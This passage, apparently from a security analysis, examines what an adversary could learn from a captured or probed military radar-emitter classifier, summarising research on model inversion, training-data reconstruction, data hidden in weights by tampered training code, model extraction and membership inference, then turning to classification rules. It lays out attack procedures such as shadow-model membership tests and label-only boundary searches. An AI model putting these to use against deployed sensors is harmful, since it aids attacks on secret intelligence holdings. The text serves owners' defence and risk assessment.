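The published experiment closest to a military sensor used ordinary photographs. Shumaker and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image network with more than 100 million weights, to sort military vehicles into five classes: tanks, self-propelled artillery, air defence, and two families of Soviet-designed armoured vehicles, the BMP and the BTR. The network classified about 70% of test images correctly. They then reconstructed 50 images per class and gave them, with the five class names, to an AI model that matches pictures with text. This second model picked the right name for 26% of the reconstructed images, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

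In a second trial, they trained both the generator and the image-reading models on the vehicle dataset itself, including the classifier's training data, which raised the figure to 33%. This is a deliberate worst case, since a captor who already had the training data would not need to attack the model.

The attack scored 100% on another measure, the share of images from the first trial that a separately trained vehicle classifier assigned to the right class. Shumaker and colleagues explain that the attack saved only images that the target model had already classified as intended, and they concede that this measure does not assess what the images look like. Their overall risk score for the first trial, 41%, is the average of this 100% and three other measures, which average 21%.

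The same method did much better on STL-10, a public set of photographs in ten everyday classes. The image-reading model identified 90% of the classes correctly from a VGG16 network's reconstructions. That network was far more accurate, at about 95% on test images. The generator was also trained on ImageNet, the large collection from which STL-10's pictures came, so the attacker started with very suitable public data. Computing time was no obstacle, since the longest run of a second, slower attack took 48 hours on two graphics processors.

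Ho and colleagues explain why classifiers are bad at judging reconstructed faces. In most earlier studies, a reconstruction counted as a success if a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, recognised the person. Some reported success rates above 90%. Ho and colleagues instead used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model, to judge whether each reconstruction matched four real photographs of the person. Gemini was right about 95% of the time on pairs of real photographs. When they re-scored 27 set-ups this way, none reached a success rate of 80%.

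| Attack | Private images | Public images behind the generator | Network | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | Faces (FaceScrub) | Faces from Flickr | ResNet18 | 91% | 28% |
| IF-GMI | Faces (FaceScrub) | Faces from Flickr | ResNet18 | 96% | 34% |
| IF-GMI | Faces (FaceScrub) | Faces in works of art | ResNet18 | 73% | 2% |
| PLGMI | Faces (CelebA) | Faces from the same collection | VGG16 | 99% | 74% |
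| PLGMI | Faces (CelebA) | Faces from Flickr | VGG16 | 89% | 48% |
| PPA | Dog breeds | Animal faces | ResNeSt101 | 82% | 75% |

Many of the failures were images that both networks accepted but that did not look like the person. In one test, the second classifier accepted 89% of them as the intended person, compared with less than 1% of randomly chosen photographs. A captor that used its own classifier to check a reconstructed signal could likewise accept one that does not resemble the real signal.

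The choice of public images strongly affected the attack's success. In one comparison, with the attack and network unchanged, switching from the same collection to Flickr faces cut success from 74% to 48%. In another, switching from Flickr faces to artworks cut it from 34% to 2%. *Rethinking Model Inversion Attacks With Patch-Wise Reconstruction* (2023) had already warned that inversion is hard without data resembling the target's. A country that captures a classifier of its own radars can record those radars whenever it likes, which gives it ideal substitute data. For radars it has never recorded, its position would be closer to that of the attacker using artworks.

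Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven* (2021), a security company's account of its testing tool, also calls inversion a "relatively fragile attack". In its trial on handwritten digits, zeros were recovered fairly accurately, but twos turned on their side came back looking like nines. The attacker in that trial had no access to the weights and had to build a substitute model first, so an adversary with the captured model should do better.

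None of these experiments used radar. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of systems that sense people and objects by radio, lists model inversion as a threat, but the information it describes as exposed is personal, such as height or gender. Nobody appears to have published an inversion of a classifier that recognises radar emitters or vehicles in radar images. The success rates for photographs are therefore only a rough guide to how well inversion would work on a threat sensor.

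### When inversion yields a real recording

Inversion usually recovers representative examples, attributes or a subset of the training data, according to *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey of the field. The attack searches for inputs that the model assigns to a class with high confidence. For a class of a thousand varied recordings, the result is likely to be a blend of their common features. If the recordings are nearly alike, the blend will be close to each of them.

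Narrow classes are therefore most at risk. A class for a single transmitter is narrow by design, and a class for a rare radar may also be narrow if its few recordings are similar. If every recording of Cedar came from a single flight, a reconstructed Cedar signal might include that flight's background noise or the quirks of its receiver, because there would be no other recordings to average them out.

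Even a blend can be sensitive. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) gives the example of a medical classifier whose typical image for one class might show a rare condition. In a threat classifier, the equivalent is the typical signal of an allied radar that the captor has never managed to measure.

*Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes another kind of model inversion attack, which can produce different reconstructions for different records in a class. The attacker trains a second network to reconstruct an input from the class scores the classifier gave it. To rebuild a particular signal, a captor would need the scores the model gave that signal. A sensor that logs its scores for each contact may be storing what the captor needs, so its owner should treat those logs as sensitive.

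### Reconstructing individual recordings

A separate family of attacks works backwards from the weights and aims at actual records. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, built theirs on a mathematical result about certain networks that separate two classes. If training continues for long enough, the weights come close to satisfying

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

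θ stands for all the weights, xᵢ for one training record, and yᵢ for its class, written as +1 or −1. ∇Φ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the network's output for that record fastest, and λᵢ is how heavily the record counts. In other words, the finished weights are a sum of contributions from individual training records. The attacker knows θ, fills in random guesses for the records and their λ values, and adjusts the guesses until the sum matches.

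Only the records nearest the border between the classes have a λ above zero, so the attack can recover only those. In a threat classifier, they would be the recordings that most resemble another emitter's signals, such as an unusual mode or a poor intercept. These might interest a captor more than typical recordings.

Haim and colleagues first tested their method on 20 points on a circle, each described by two numbers, much as the three-emitter classifier describes a signal by frequency and interval. They recovered all 20 with a little noise, while ordinary inversion found seven. They then trained a three-layer network with about four million weights on 500 small colour photographs of vehicles and animals. From the weights they rebuilt dozens of the photographs, which were noisy but easy to recognise. However, they made 100 attempts with 1,000 candidate images each, and picked out the best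 results by comparing them with the real training images, which a captor would not have.

*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the attack to more than two classes and to networks trained on 5,000 images. It left time series, tabular data and convolutional networks, the usual type for images, to future work. The paper therefore doesn't show that the attack works on raw radio samples, which are time series, or on pulse measurements, which are tabular.

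Later theory shows how much this attack also depends on prior knowledge. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that infinitely many false sets of records can satisfy the equation just as well as the true one. For instance, replacing one recording at 2.0 milliseconds with two at 1.9 and 2.1, each counting half as much, leaves the sum unchanged as long as no part of the network switches on or off. When they trained a network on photographs with a small secret shift in pixel values, the attack recovered only vague features of a few images. With a larger shift, it failed entirely.

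Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions of training data, while Refael and colleagues argue that well-trained networks are harder to attack. Prior knowledge may explain the disagreement, because Haim's team gave its attack the range of valid pixel values and Refael's team withheld such knowledge. Refael's result is less reassuring for a military owner, since an enemy knows its own radars' frequencies and pulse intervals and can discard impossible reconstructions.

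*Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows when the weights determine the border records exactly. In a linear two-layer network, the equation gives only a weighted sum of the records, so individual ones can't be separated. If each neuron cubes its input, the records can be recovered if the network is wide enough. The proof requires at least *d*(*d* + 1) ÷ 2 neurons for *d* measurements, which is 15 for five pulse measurements and 524,800 for 1,024 raw samples. Practical networks rarely use such neurons, so these figures show how the difficulty grows with the input and should not serve as a safety limit.

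Shen and colleagues also give a simpler rule that owners can apply to networks suited to this kind of attack. Recovering *k* records of *d* numbers each means solving for *k* × (*d* + 1) unknowns, and the equation gives only one constraint per weight. A network with 100,000 weights could therefore determine at most about 16,700 border records of five measurements, or 97 records of 1,024 samples. If a model has many more border records than that, this attack can't in general recover them all. A model below the limit isn't necessarily vulnerable, but it is worth testing.

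An attacker who also knows the weights from before training has an advantage. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) prove that an attacker with both sets of weights can, with high probability, recover training data from a sufficiently wide network in which only the final layer learns. Haigh's receiver design is similar because it retrains only the final part in flight. An enemy that had the pre-flight version from an earlier loss could compare it with the newly captured model to look for signals recorded on the last mission. A model adapted from a public one has the same weakness, because anyone can download the starting weights.

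Membership inference attacks test whether a particular record was in the training data. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that, for data the attacker has designed to be difficult, a sufficiently accurate test makes reconstruction possible.

### Data hidden in the weights

The leaks described so far are accidental. In *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities*, a briefing from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta (2019) warn that someone who tampers with the training software can make a model carry its training data on purpose. The altered code compresses and encrypts the data, converts it to digits, and writes them into the least significant digits of the model's parameters. In their example, a threshold of 0.323750 becomes 0.329833, and the last four digits hold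 part of the encrypted data. Such small changes may have little effect on accuracy, so ordinary tests could miss them.

A network with four million weights and one spare byte in each could carry four megabytes of recordings, enough for 200,000 pulses at five measurements each and four bytes per measurement. Even if the original recordings never left a secure building, every aircraft carrying the model would also carry a copy of them. An accomplice who recovered one copy of the model and held the key could read them.

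Rounding the weights, which developers often do to fit a model on a small chip, would destroy data hidden in their final digits. It might not stop a second method in the same briefing, in which the tampered code adds artificial training examples whose labels encode the hidden data. Anyone who later feeds the same examples to the model can read the labels back. Kegelmeyer (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, advises buyers to insist on seeing the training data and internals of any model they are supplied, and then to inspect them. He adds, "Good luck; tools are scarce." There seems to be no publicly known case of such tampering in a military model.

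### From captured equipment to a working model

A captor must first get the model off the equipment. Researchers have reported recovering whole or partial models from commercial chips, so an owner should not assume that a processor will protect the model stored on it. Encryption and tamper protection can make recovery harder, and so may damage to the equipment in a crash.

There appears to be no public case of an enemy extracting and exploiting the learned model from a recovered drone or jammer. This is weak evidence that it has not happened. The National Security Archive's *From Captured MiGs to Space "Junk"* (2018), a collection of declassified American documents, notes that almost all records of work on captured equipment stayed classified for decades.

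The documents do show how much effort states put into captured equipment. American intelligence spent years seeking parts of the Soviet SA-2 air-defence missile, and the CIA gave the military information that helped develop countermeasures that reduced aircraft losses over North Vietnam. But when American specialists finally gained access to SA-2 components that Israel had captured in 1967, the vans holding the guidance radar and its computer were too badly damaged to exploit.

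The US Air Force still has a squadron for this work, which had 87 members when the service's own magazine published Shapiro's *Acquire, Assess, Exploit*. The squadron's historian told Shapiro that a MiG-15 fighter delivered by a North Korean defector in 1953 showed that earlier American assessments were 98% correct. That figure comes from an organisation judging its own predecessors, but it is valuable to be able to check assessments against the real equipment.

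### A captured model compared with a captured library

| What the captor wants to know | From a library | From a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Which emitters the owner can identify | Read the rows | Read the class list, or run known signals if the names are missing |
| An emitter's typical parameters | Read the ranges | Estimate them by inversion, with doubtful accuracy |
| Whether the sensor will recognise a certain mode | Compare the mode with the rows | Run the mode through the model |
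| Whether the owner has ever recorded that mode | Infer it from the rows, with some doubt | Often impossible to tell |
| What the original recordings looked like | Not in the file | Possibly recoverable in part |

A captured model is weaker evidence than a captured library of what its owner has heard. Suppose the signal at 3.2 GHz and 1.55 milliseconds, which matched no row of the invented library, is a reserve mode of Alder. The missing row suggests the owner has never heard it. The classifier scores Alder highest, but the captor can't tell whether the owner recorded the mode or the model merely extended Alder's region that far. The difference matters a great deal for finding a leak or judging the enemy's intelligence service, but it may not matter for planning an attack, since the sensor would probably report Alder either way.

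For a captor interested in its own radars, a model can be about as useful as a library, because the captor can feed it those radars' signals, see how the sensor would respond, and find the smallest change that would alter the response. For the radars of third countries or the owner's allies, losing a library is worse than losing a model, because the library lists parameters that model inversion might get badly wrong.

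The recordings are the only thing a model may hold that a library does not. They could expose signal collection through the noise, timing or receiver quirks of a particular intercept. Successful reconstructions so far have come from small networks and a few thousand images at most, so today's published methods probably could not recover recordings in bulk from a large model trained on millions of pulses. However, a captor can keep the weights and try again as better methods appear.

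## What an adversary can learn by probing a working system

An adversary without a copy of the model can still send signals to the sensor and watch how it responds. The adversary might use the responses to locate the borders between classes, build an imitation of the model, or test whether the owner has recorded a particular signal. How much it learns depends mainly on what it can see of the responses and how many signals it can send.

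### From scores to reactions

An adversary learns the most from a system that outputs a score for every class. A label reveals only the highest-scoring class, and an access decision, such as a radio network admitting one transmitter and refusing another, reveals even less. In the field, an adversary can usually observe only a visible reaction, such as a jammer switching on or an aircraft turning away.

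The differences can be expressed in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For a classifier with three classes, these are the upper limits:

| Output | Most that one signal can reveal |
|---|---|
| All three scores, to three decimal places | 18.9 bits |
| Label | 1.6 bits |
| Access decision | 1 bit |
| Yes-or-no reaction that the prober misreads one time in five | 0.3 bits |

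A prober who can see exact scores from the classifier for the three invented radars can find the border between Alder and Birch at one frequency, and the weight on pulse interval, with two signals. A signal at 3.0 GHz with a pulse interval of 1.4 milliseconds gets a probability of 7.6% for Alder, and Birch gets nearly all the rest. At 1.6 milliseconds, Alder gets 92.4%. The natural logarithm of the ratio of Alder's probability to Birch's is −2.5 for the first signal and +2.5 for the second. It therefore rises by 25 per millisecond, which is the weight, and crosses zero at 1.5 milliseconds, which is the border. A third signal at another frequency would let the prober copy the classifier exactly.

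A prober who sees only labels has to search for the border between them. The prober knows that 1 millisecond produces "Birch" and 2 milliseconds produces "Alder", so they try 1.5 and keep halving the gap. Ten signals locate the border to within a thousandth of a millisecond. They don't reveal the weight of 25, which a captor could use to work out how precisely the receiver measures.

If the prober sees only reactions and misreads one in five, it has to repeat each step and take the majority result. With eleven repeats per step, or 110 transmissions, it has an 89% chance of getting all ten steps right. That figure is optimistic because, near the border, the receiver's own measurement errors would make its reaction vary from one pulse train to the next.

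### Reading a radar's priorities from its behaviour

A system's reactions can also reveal how it makes decisions. The best-developed mathematics for this concerns cognitive radars, which adapt their waveform or beam to the target. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) set out the problem of inferring an enemy radar's goals from its behaviour. Krishnamurthy's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats it more fully. The prober flies drones through deliberate manoeuvres, records how the radar responds, and checks whether a single set of priorities could explain every response. The test comes from economics, where a shopper's purchases at different prices reveal their preferences.

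Suppose a radar divides its beam time between drones A and B. It has a budget of 1, and the harder a drone manoeuvres, the more or less of that budget each unit of time on it may use. In the first round, each unit uses 1 for A and 2 for B. In the second round, these rates are swapped. If the radar gives A and B 0.2 and 0.4 units in the first round, then 0.4 and 0.2 in the second, it uses its whole budget both times. But in each round the other split would have used only 0.8. The radar therefore chose each split over the other when both were within budget, and no fixed set of priorities can explain that. Splits of 0.6 and 0.2, then 0.2 and 0.6, would be consistent with fixed priorities, because in each round the other split would have used 1.4, which exceeds the budget.

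If a radar passes the test, many different sets of priorities could still explain its choices. Even so, the prober may know enough to predict the radar's next response and plan jamming against it. *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (2022) found that a radar could greatly disturb the prober's estimate by sacrificing a little performance. This kind of probing reveals how a radar ranks its targets, but not which enemy signals its owner has recorded.

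### Copying a model from its answers

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs, collects the outputs and trains a working copy on the pairs. Wang and Luan (2026) write in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that the attacker can then use a successful copy for model inversion and other attacks on the training data. The attacker can query the copy as freely as a captured model, but the copy's errors will carry over into whatever the attacker infers from it.

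Copying the three-emitter classifier takes only a handful of queries because it is so simple. Image classifiers need far more. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) allowed its label-only attacks 5,000 queries against a network with ten classes and 150,000 against one with 100. If an aircraft spent two hours a day within range of the prober, and each signal and reaction took 30 seconds, collecting 5,000 answers would take about three weeks and collecting 150,000 would take about 20 months. The owner would probably update the model well before the 20 months were up, so the prober would be fitting one copy to several versions. A model that uses five pulse measurements might need fewer queries than an image network, but the prober would also have to allow for misread reactions.

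*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes extraction as harder when the attacker's data come from a different distribution than the target model's training data. As with inversion, an enemy would therefore be best able to extract the part of the model that deals with its own radars.

Reactions are also ambiguous. A jammer may be responding to a different radar, or may start so late that the prober can't tell which signal set it off. A crew may have orders not to jam, and a receiver that only warns its crew gives no outward sign. If the prober sees no reaction, the sensor may have failed to recognise the signal, or it may have recognised it without the crew visibly responding.

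Probing also carries a risk for the prober, because the sensor being tested may be recording its signals. A pulse interval that shrinks in even steps from 2 milliseconds to 1 doesn't look like ordinary radar operation and could alert the sensor's owner to the probing. The risk is greatest for a wartime reserve mode. The F-35s that failed to identify an SA-20 in 2022 still recorded its signal. If a force transmits a reserve mode to test whether the enemy recognizes it, it may give the enemy its first recording of that mode. The force could transmit a rough imitation instead, but the result would apply only to the imitation.

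### Membership inference and shadow models

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology considers this a breach of confidentiality. For a radar's owner, a positive result could mean that somebody intercepted a transmission the radar made on a known day at a known place, which would narrow down where the receiver was.

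The attack exploits a model's tendency to give more confident or more accurate answers for examples it was trained on than for new ones. The attacker doesn't know in advance how large that difference will be. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced a way to measure it using shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains itself:

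1. The attacker gathers signals that resemble the target's training data and divides them into several sets.
2. It trains one shadow model on half of each set and keeps the other half back.
3. It runs both halves through the shadow model and marks each output "in" or "out", according to whether the model was trained on that signal.
4. It trains a second classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs.
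5. It sends the signal in question to the real target and gives the target's output to the attack model.

A simpler attack sets a threshold, for instance by treating every signal with a low enough error as a member of the training set. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) found that this method came close to the accuracy of attacks that use shadow models.

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) is more precise because it allows for some signals being easier to classify than others. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the signal in question and some without, and converts each model's confidence *p* in the correct class to log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Suppose this number averages 4 for models trained with the signal and 2 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target model's confidence is 99%, its number is 4.6. That value is about 24 times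 as likely under a bell curve centred on 4 as under one centred on 2, which is strong evidence that the target was trained on the signal.

Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, measured how much worse an attack performs when the attacker sees less of the model's output. They trained small networks on 2,000 images each and ran them on a cheap microcontroller. One attack used all the output scores, another used only the label, and a third used only the chip's power consumption while it classified the image. The results below are the chance that the attack ranks a random training image above a random new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

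| Images | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | All scores | Label only | Power only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100% | 92% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 100% | 83% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 85% | 25% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| CINIC-10 (objects and animals) | 94% | 19% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Hiding the scores helped, but less than one might expect from the difference in bits. An attacker who sees only labels can alter an input gradually until its label changes, then use the size of the alteration as a measure of the model's confidence. This takes many queries per image, and the version tested here also used 256 reference models. The power attack requires physical access to the device and a second device of the same type, so it is a threat to exported or lost equipment but not to an aircraft in flight.

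The attacks worked best on the networks that were least accurate on new images. Nobody would field a sensor with 19% accuracy, and on the digit classifier, the most usable of the four, no attack did much better than guessing. However, a sensor with good average accuracy may have memorised its few recordings of a rare radar.

### The over-the-air experiments

Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu presented an early version of the first membership attack on a radio classifier at a workshop in 2020. *Membership Inference Attack and Defense for Wireless Signal Classifiers with Deep Learning* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021) gives the full account. The work had US Army funding, but the target was a civilian 5G base station that used a neural network to admit authorised devices and refuse others, based on phase and power measurements for 16 bits of signal. The results appear to come from simulated signals.

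Unlike a photograph, a signal changes on its way through the air, so the adversary never sees the version the base station received, which might be in the training data. In Shi and Sagduyu's attack, the adversary trained a surrogate, a substitute classifier, on its own version of each signal and on whether the base station then admitted the sender. The surrogate needed only 1,000 training signals to classify devices with almost 100% accuracy, while the base station's network had 8,000.

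In the harder test, the same devices could produce signals both in and outside the training data. The attack was right 88.6% of the time when the authorised devices had strong signals (about 10 decibels above the noise) and 77.0% when they had weak ones (3 decibels). With weak signals, it identified only 63% of those that were in the training data.

In the easier test, the network had learned 20 classes of device, and all the signals from outside the training data came from one other device at a different location. The adversary could also see the network's scores. The attack's accuracy rose to 97.9%, but the attack may have been recognising an unfamiliar device rather than an unfamiliar recording. That may be more useful to a military adversary, which would usually rather know whether its enemy has ever recorded a particular ship's radar than whether one specific pulse is on file.

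The attack looks less practical for two further reasons. To train its membership test in the easier setting, the adversary used 1,000 signals it knew were in the training data and 1,000 it knew were not. An enemy would need inside help to get such a list. The attack was also fragile. Shi and Sagduyu repeated the strong-signal test using several slightly altered versions of each signal and averaging the results. Even the smallest alteration cut the share of members found from 86% to 54%. Using the highest result instead of the average found every member, but also flagged 57% of the non-members.

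Their defence adds small changes to the scores. The base station trains its own membership attack, then searches for changes that push that attack's output towards 50% without altering the winning class. In the easier test, this cut the real attack's accuracy from 97.9% to 50%, the same as guessing. In the harder test, it cut accuracy by only about 5%. The adversary did not retrain its attack against the defence, and one that did might do better. Because the winning class never changes, the defence can't stop an attack that relies only on labels or reactions.

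Researchers have since applied membership inference to other radio systems, mostly ones that sense people. *Exposing Privacy Vulnerabilities in mmWave Sensing via Membership Inference Attacks* (Rayl, Chien and colleagues, 2025) applies it to millimetre-wave sensing. *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025) uses four shadow models to test Wi-Fi sensing at two levels, a single stretch of signal and all the signals from one person. The military equivalents would be one intercept and all the intercepts from one emitter. The earlier *Differentially Private Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG-DP) for Radar-based Human Activity Recognition* (2024) trained its main attack on 25 known members and 25 non-members, too few to conclude much about larger systems.

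*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025), a study of radio impersonation, showed that networks trained on raw received signals mix up a device's fingerprint with its surroundings and signal pattern. A membership test on such a network might therefore miss a radar that the owner recorded somewhere else, or flag a new radar because it transmits in a familiar setting. There appears to be no published membership test on a military radar classifier.

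### What a positive result is worth

The value of a result depends on how likely membership was beforehand. Suppose a test flags 80% of the signals that were in the training data and wrongly flags 10% of those that were not. The radar's owner applies it to a mode that has been on the air only once, in a remote area, and puts the chance that the enemy recorded it at 5%. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 would be members and the test would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 non-members. Only 40 of the 135 positives, or 30%, would be correct. In general,

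chance after a positive result = (*p* × *T*) ÷ (*p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *F*)

where *p* is the chance beforehand, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate.

| Chance before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

For the rarely used mode, a positive result is a reason to investigate, but the mode is still probably secret. If the mode had been used for years near a border and its owner had initially put the chance that the enemy has it at 50%, a positive result would justify treating it as known. A negative result would lower that chance to 18%, which may still be too high for an attack that depends on surprise. Shi and Sagduyu's strong-signal attack, with 86% true positives and 8% false ones, would give similar results, with a positive raising the chance from 5% to 35% or from 50% to 91%.

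In the earlier example of four reserve modes, capturing a library cut the chance of recognition from 50% to about 6%. If the air-defence force instead ran this test on all four modes and picked one with a negative result whenever there was one, the chance that its opponent had recorded the chosen mode would be about 21%. That is still a substantial gain, but testing a live sensor would mean transmitting all four modes at the enemy, so the test makes much more sense on a copy.

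A positive result might also come from a similar signal. Two radars of the same type produce nearly identical pulses, so the owner may have recorded the radar on a sister ship instead. A negative result applies only to the training data, and the owner may still have a secret recording that it left out.

The attacker may not know its own error rates either. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) retested LiRA with thresholds set on shadow models alone, since a real attacker could not use the target's training data to set them. The resulting false positive rates differed from those the attacker had aimed for. If the true rate in the example were 20% instead of 10%, a positive result would raise the probability of membership from 5% to only 17%, but the attacker would still believe it was 30%. The records that LiRA flagged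 most confidently also changed considerably when the team retrained the target, although its overall ranking of records was more stable.

### Whether an enemy could get the access these attacks need

The main objection to all this is that laboratory attackers have access no enemy would have. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) makes a strong version of this case, based on 61 combinations of attack and dataset from influential papers. Of the 37 with enough information to judge, 27 targeted models that did more than ten percentage points worse on new data than on training data. When one in ten records tested came from the training data, only 16 of the 61 were reliable, meaning that at least 95% of the records they identified as training data had been in it. No attack was both reliable and practical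 to run against an accurate model that had not memorised its training data.

Some of these standards are too strict for military secrets. Jebreel and colleagues require 95% precision because anything less lets a person plausibly deny having been in a medical dataset. Intelligence services routinely act on weaker evidence, and Jebreel and colleagues accept that less certain results can provide leads. They also rule out attacks that need as much computation as training the target, but a state could easily manage that for a small classifier. The computation needed is also falling. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that outperforms earlier ones with less than 5% of the computation.

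Access is the harder obstacle, but an enemy could gain it in several ways. An exported sensor could provide an identical device for power measurements, and possibly the model itself. An insider could supply a list of signals that were in the training data, which Shi and Sagduyu's attack requires. Shared interfaces can expose scores that normally stay on the aircraft. Shi and Sagduyu suggest that their classifier could run as an application on a radio network's shared control platform, and a test laboratory that lets several allies submit signals to a model would create a similar opening. An enemy with a captured copy of the model could query it without limit.

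Each of these routes has drawbacks for the enemy. An export version may contain a different model, an insider's list may be out of date, and an interface may log every query. Without any of these routes, an enemy watching from a distance could probably find a few boundaries that matter to it, such as the point at which a jammer responds, but would struggle to copy a whole model or tell whether a particular signal had been collected.

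## Classifying and sharing the model and its training data

A learned sensor model needs a classification level before anyone can load it onto a drone or send it to an ally. The level determines who may handle the model, which networks may carry it, and how its holders must store and destroy it. Choosing a level is difficult because the model may hold traces of its training recordings without being a copy of them, and nobody can say exactly how much a determined captor would recover.

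The rules for American forces are in the Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025). Information is Confidential if its disclosure would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Only designated senior officials can classify information for the first time. They record their decisions in a security classification guide, which everyone else applies.

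Classification levels depend on how much harm disclosure would do, not on how likely disclosure is. A model on a drone that will probably crash in enemy territory has the same level as an identical copy in a locked laboratory. The likelihood of capture matters later, when a commander decides whether to risk a model of that level on a mission.

### The highest level of the training data

The simplest rule is to classify a model at the highest level of any data used to train it. Jason Matheny, founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former head of the American intelligence agencies' research arm, recommended this at an intelligence conference in September 2019. Strout (2019) reports in *The 3 major security threats to AI* that he gave model inversion as the reason.

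A security officer can apply this rule using only the markings on the recordings, without knowing anything about neural networks. The rule also accounts for attacks that nobody has invented yet, which matters because American officials can classify information for up to 25 years.

However, the rule does not account for how much the model retains. One Top Secret recording among a million would make the whole model Top Secret, even if training left no recoverable trace of it. The evidence for inversion is also weaker than Matheny's advice implies, at least for military images. When Shumaker and colleagues attacked a classifier of military vehicles, their reconstructions were recognisable only slightly more often than chance.

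The rule can also set a model's classification level too low. A model trained entirely on unclassified recordings of 200 radars would be unclassified, although its class list would show an enemy which radars the owner could identify and perhaps which it had missed.

Much of the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Under the Defense Department manual, officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need. If a trained model counts as new information, this principle favours leaving it unclassified unless someone can describe the damage its disclosure would cause. If the model counts as a copy of its training data, it keeps the data's classification until someone shows that the model no longer needs it.

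The manual's approach to equipment suggests a middle position. Officials may classify hardware if it reveals secrets or if someone could exploit it to reveal them. If they applied this test to a model, its classification level would depend on what a captor could extract, so they would need evidence about extraction attacks.

### Conditions for downgrading

Amaya and McDonald (2025), in *Securing Sensitive AI*, describe what such evidence might look like. Both work for ECS, a contractor that sells model testing and security services to federal agencies, and their article ends by inviting readers to hire the company. They think a model should keep the level of its training data by default. They would consider downgrading it only in rare, mission-critical cases that meet four conditions:

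1. The owner identifies what makes the data sensitive: its content, its source, or details such as location and image resolution.
2. The owner shows with technical evidence that the model no longer contains or reveals the sensitive element.
3. Testers attack the model and carry out a formal privacy evaluation.
4. The owner keeps monitoring and controlling the model afterwards.

ECS would earn money from several of these steps, but the conditions are sensible. The second is the hardest to meet, because a failed attack shows only that one method did not work. The fourth is impossible to meet for a model on a lost drone, because the owner can neither monitor nor recall the model. An owner who lowers a model's classification so that it can be used on expendable equipment should therefore treat the decision as permanent.

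Officials can also lower a model's classification over time. The manual permits this when the information no longer needs its original protection and a lower level would protect it properly, and officials can set the timetable when they first classify it. A model might qualify once the enemy has replaced the radars it recognises. Officials would still have to consider any secret that lasts longer, such as the location of a receiver that is still collecting signals.

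### Classification by compilation

Classification by compilation means classifying a collection because its parts together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. A collection of unclassified items can become classified this way, and a collection of items at one level can move to a higher one. For example, USS Pueblo's receivers were individually unclassified but revealing in combination.

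Under the manual, officials should avoid classifying a collection merely because it contains a lot of information, unless they can describe the damage. The US Navy's instructions were once looser. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that monitors government secrecy, the Navy told its classifiers to consider compilation because of the large volume of data on Navy systems.

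Specialists disagree about the principle of classifying a collection as a whole, according to a chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Another text hosted there recommends classifying the revealing items instead. An official who did this from the start would not need a separate rule about collections.

Neither approach suits a model's weights well. An official can point to two paragraphs in a document, explain what they reveal together, and delete one. Nobody can mark the part of a network that came from Cedar, the invented missile-guidance radar, or cut it out cleanly. A compilation also keeps its parts intact, whereas training discards most of the detail in the recordings. A model can therefore reveal less about any one intercept than its recordings do, but more about what the owner can recognise than any one recording does.

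Gaps in the owner's recordings are the most awkward to classify. If the owner has never recorded Cedar's second mode, there is no recording to classify, but a captor can still discover the gap from the model. The official could classify the class list and the accuracy figures because, according to the manual, secrets about hardware are often found in its documentation. But a captor with its own radars could work out much of the class list anyway.

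### One classifier and two requests

Suppose an owner has trained a classifier on 1,000 recordings each of Alder, Birch and Cedar. The Alder and Birch recordings are unclassified. Of the Cedar recordings, 990 are Secret, and ten are Top Secret because they came from a hidden receiver near a test range. A commander wants the classifier on 200 expendable drones, and an ally has asked for a copy.

The commander should assume that the enemy will get a working copy of the model. If half the drones, 100 in all, are lost, and a captor has a 2% chance of recovering a working model from each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

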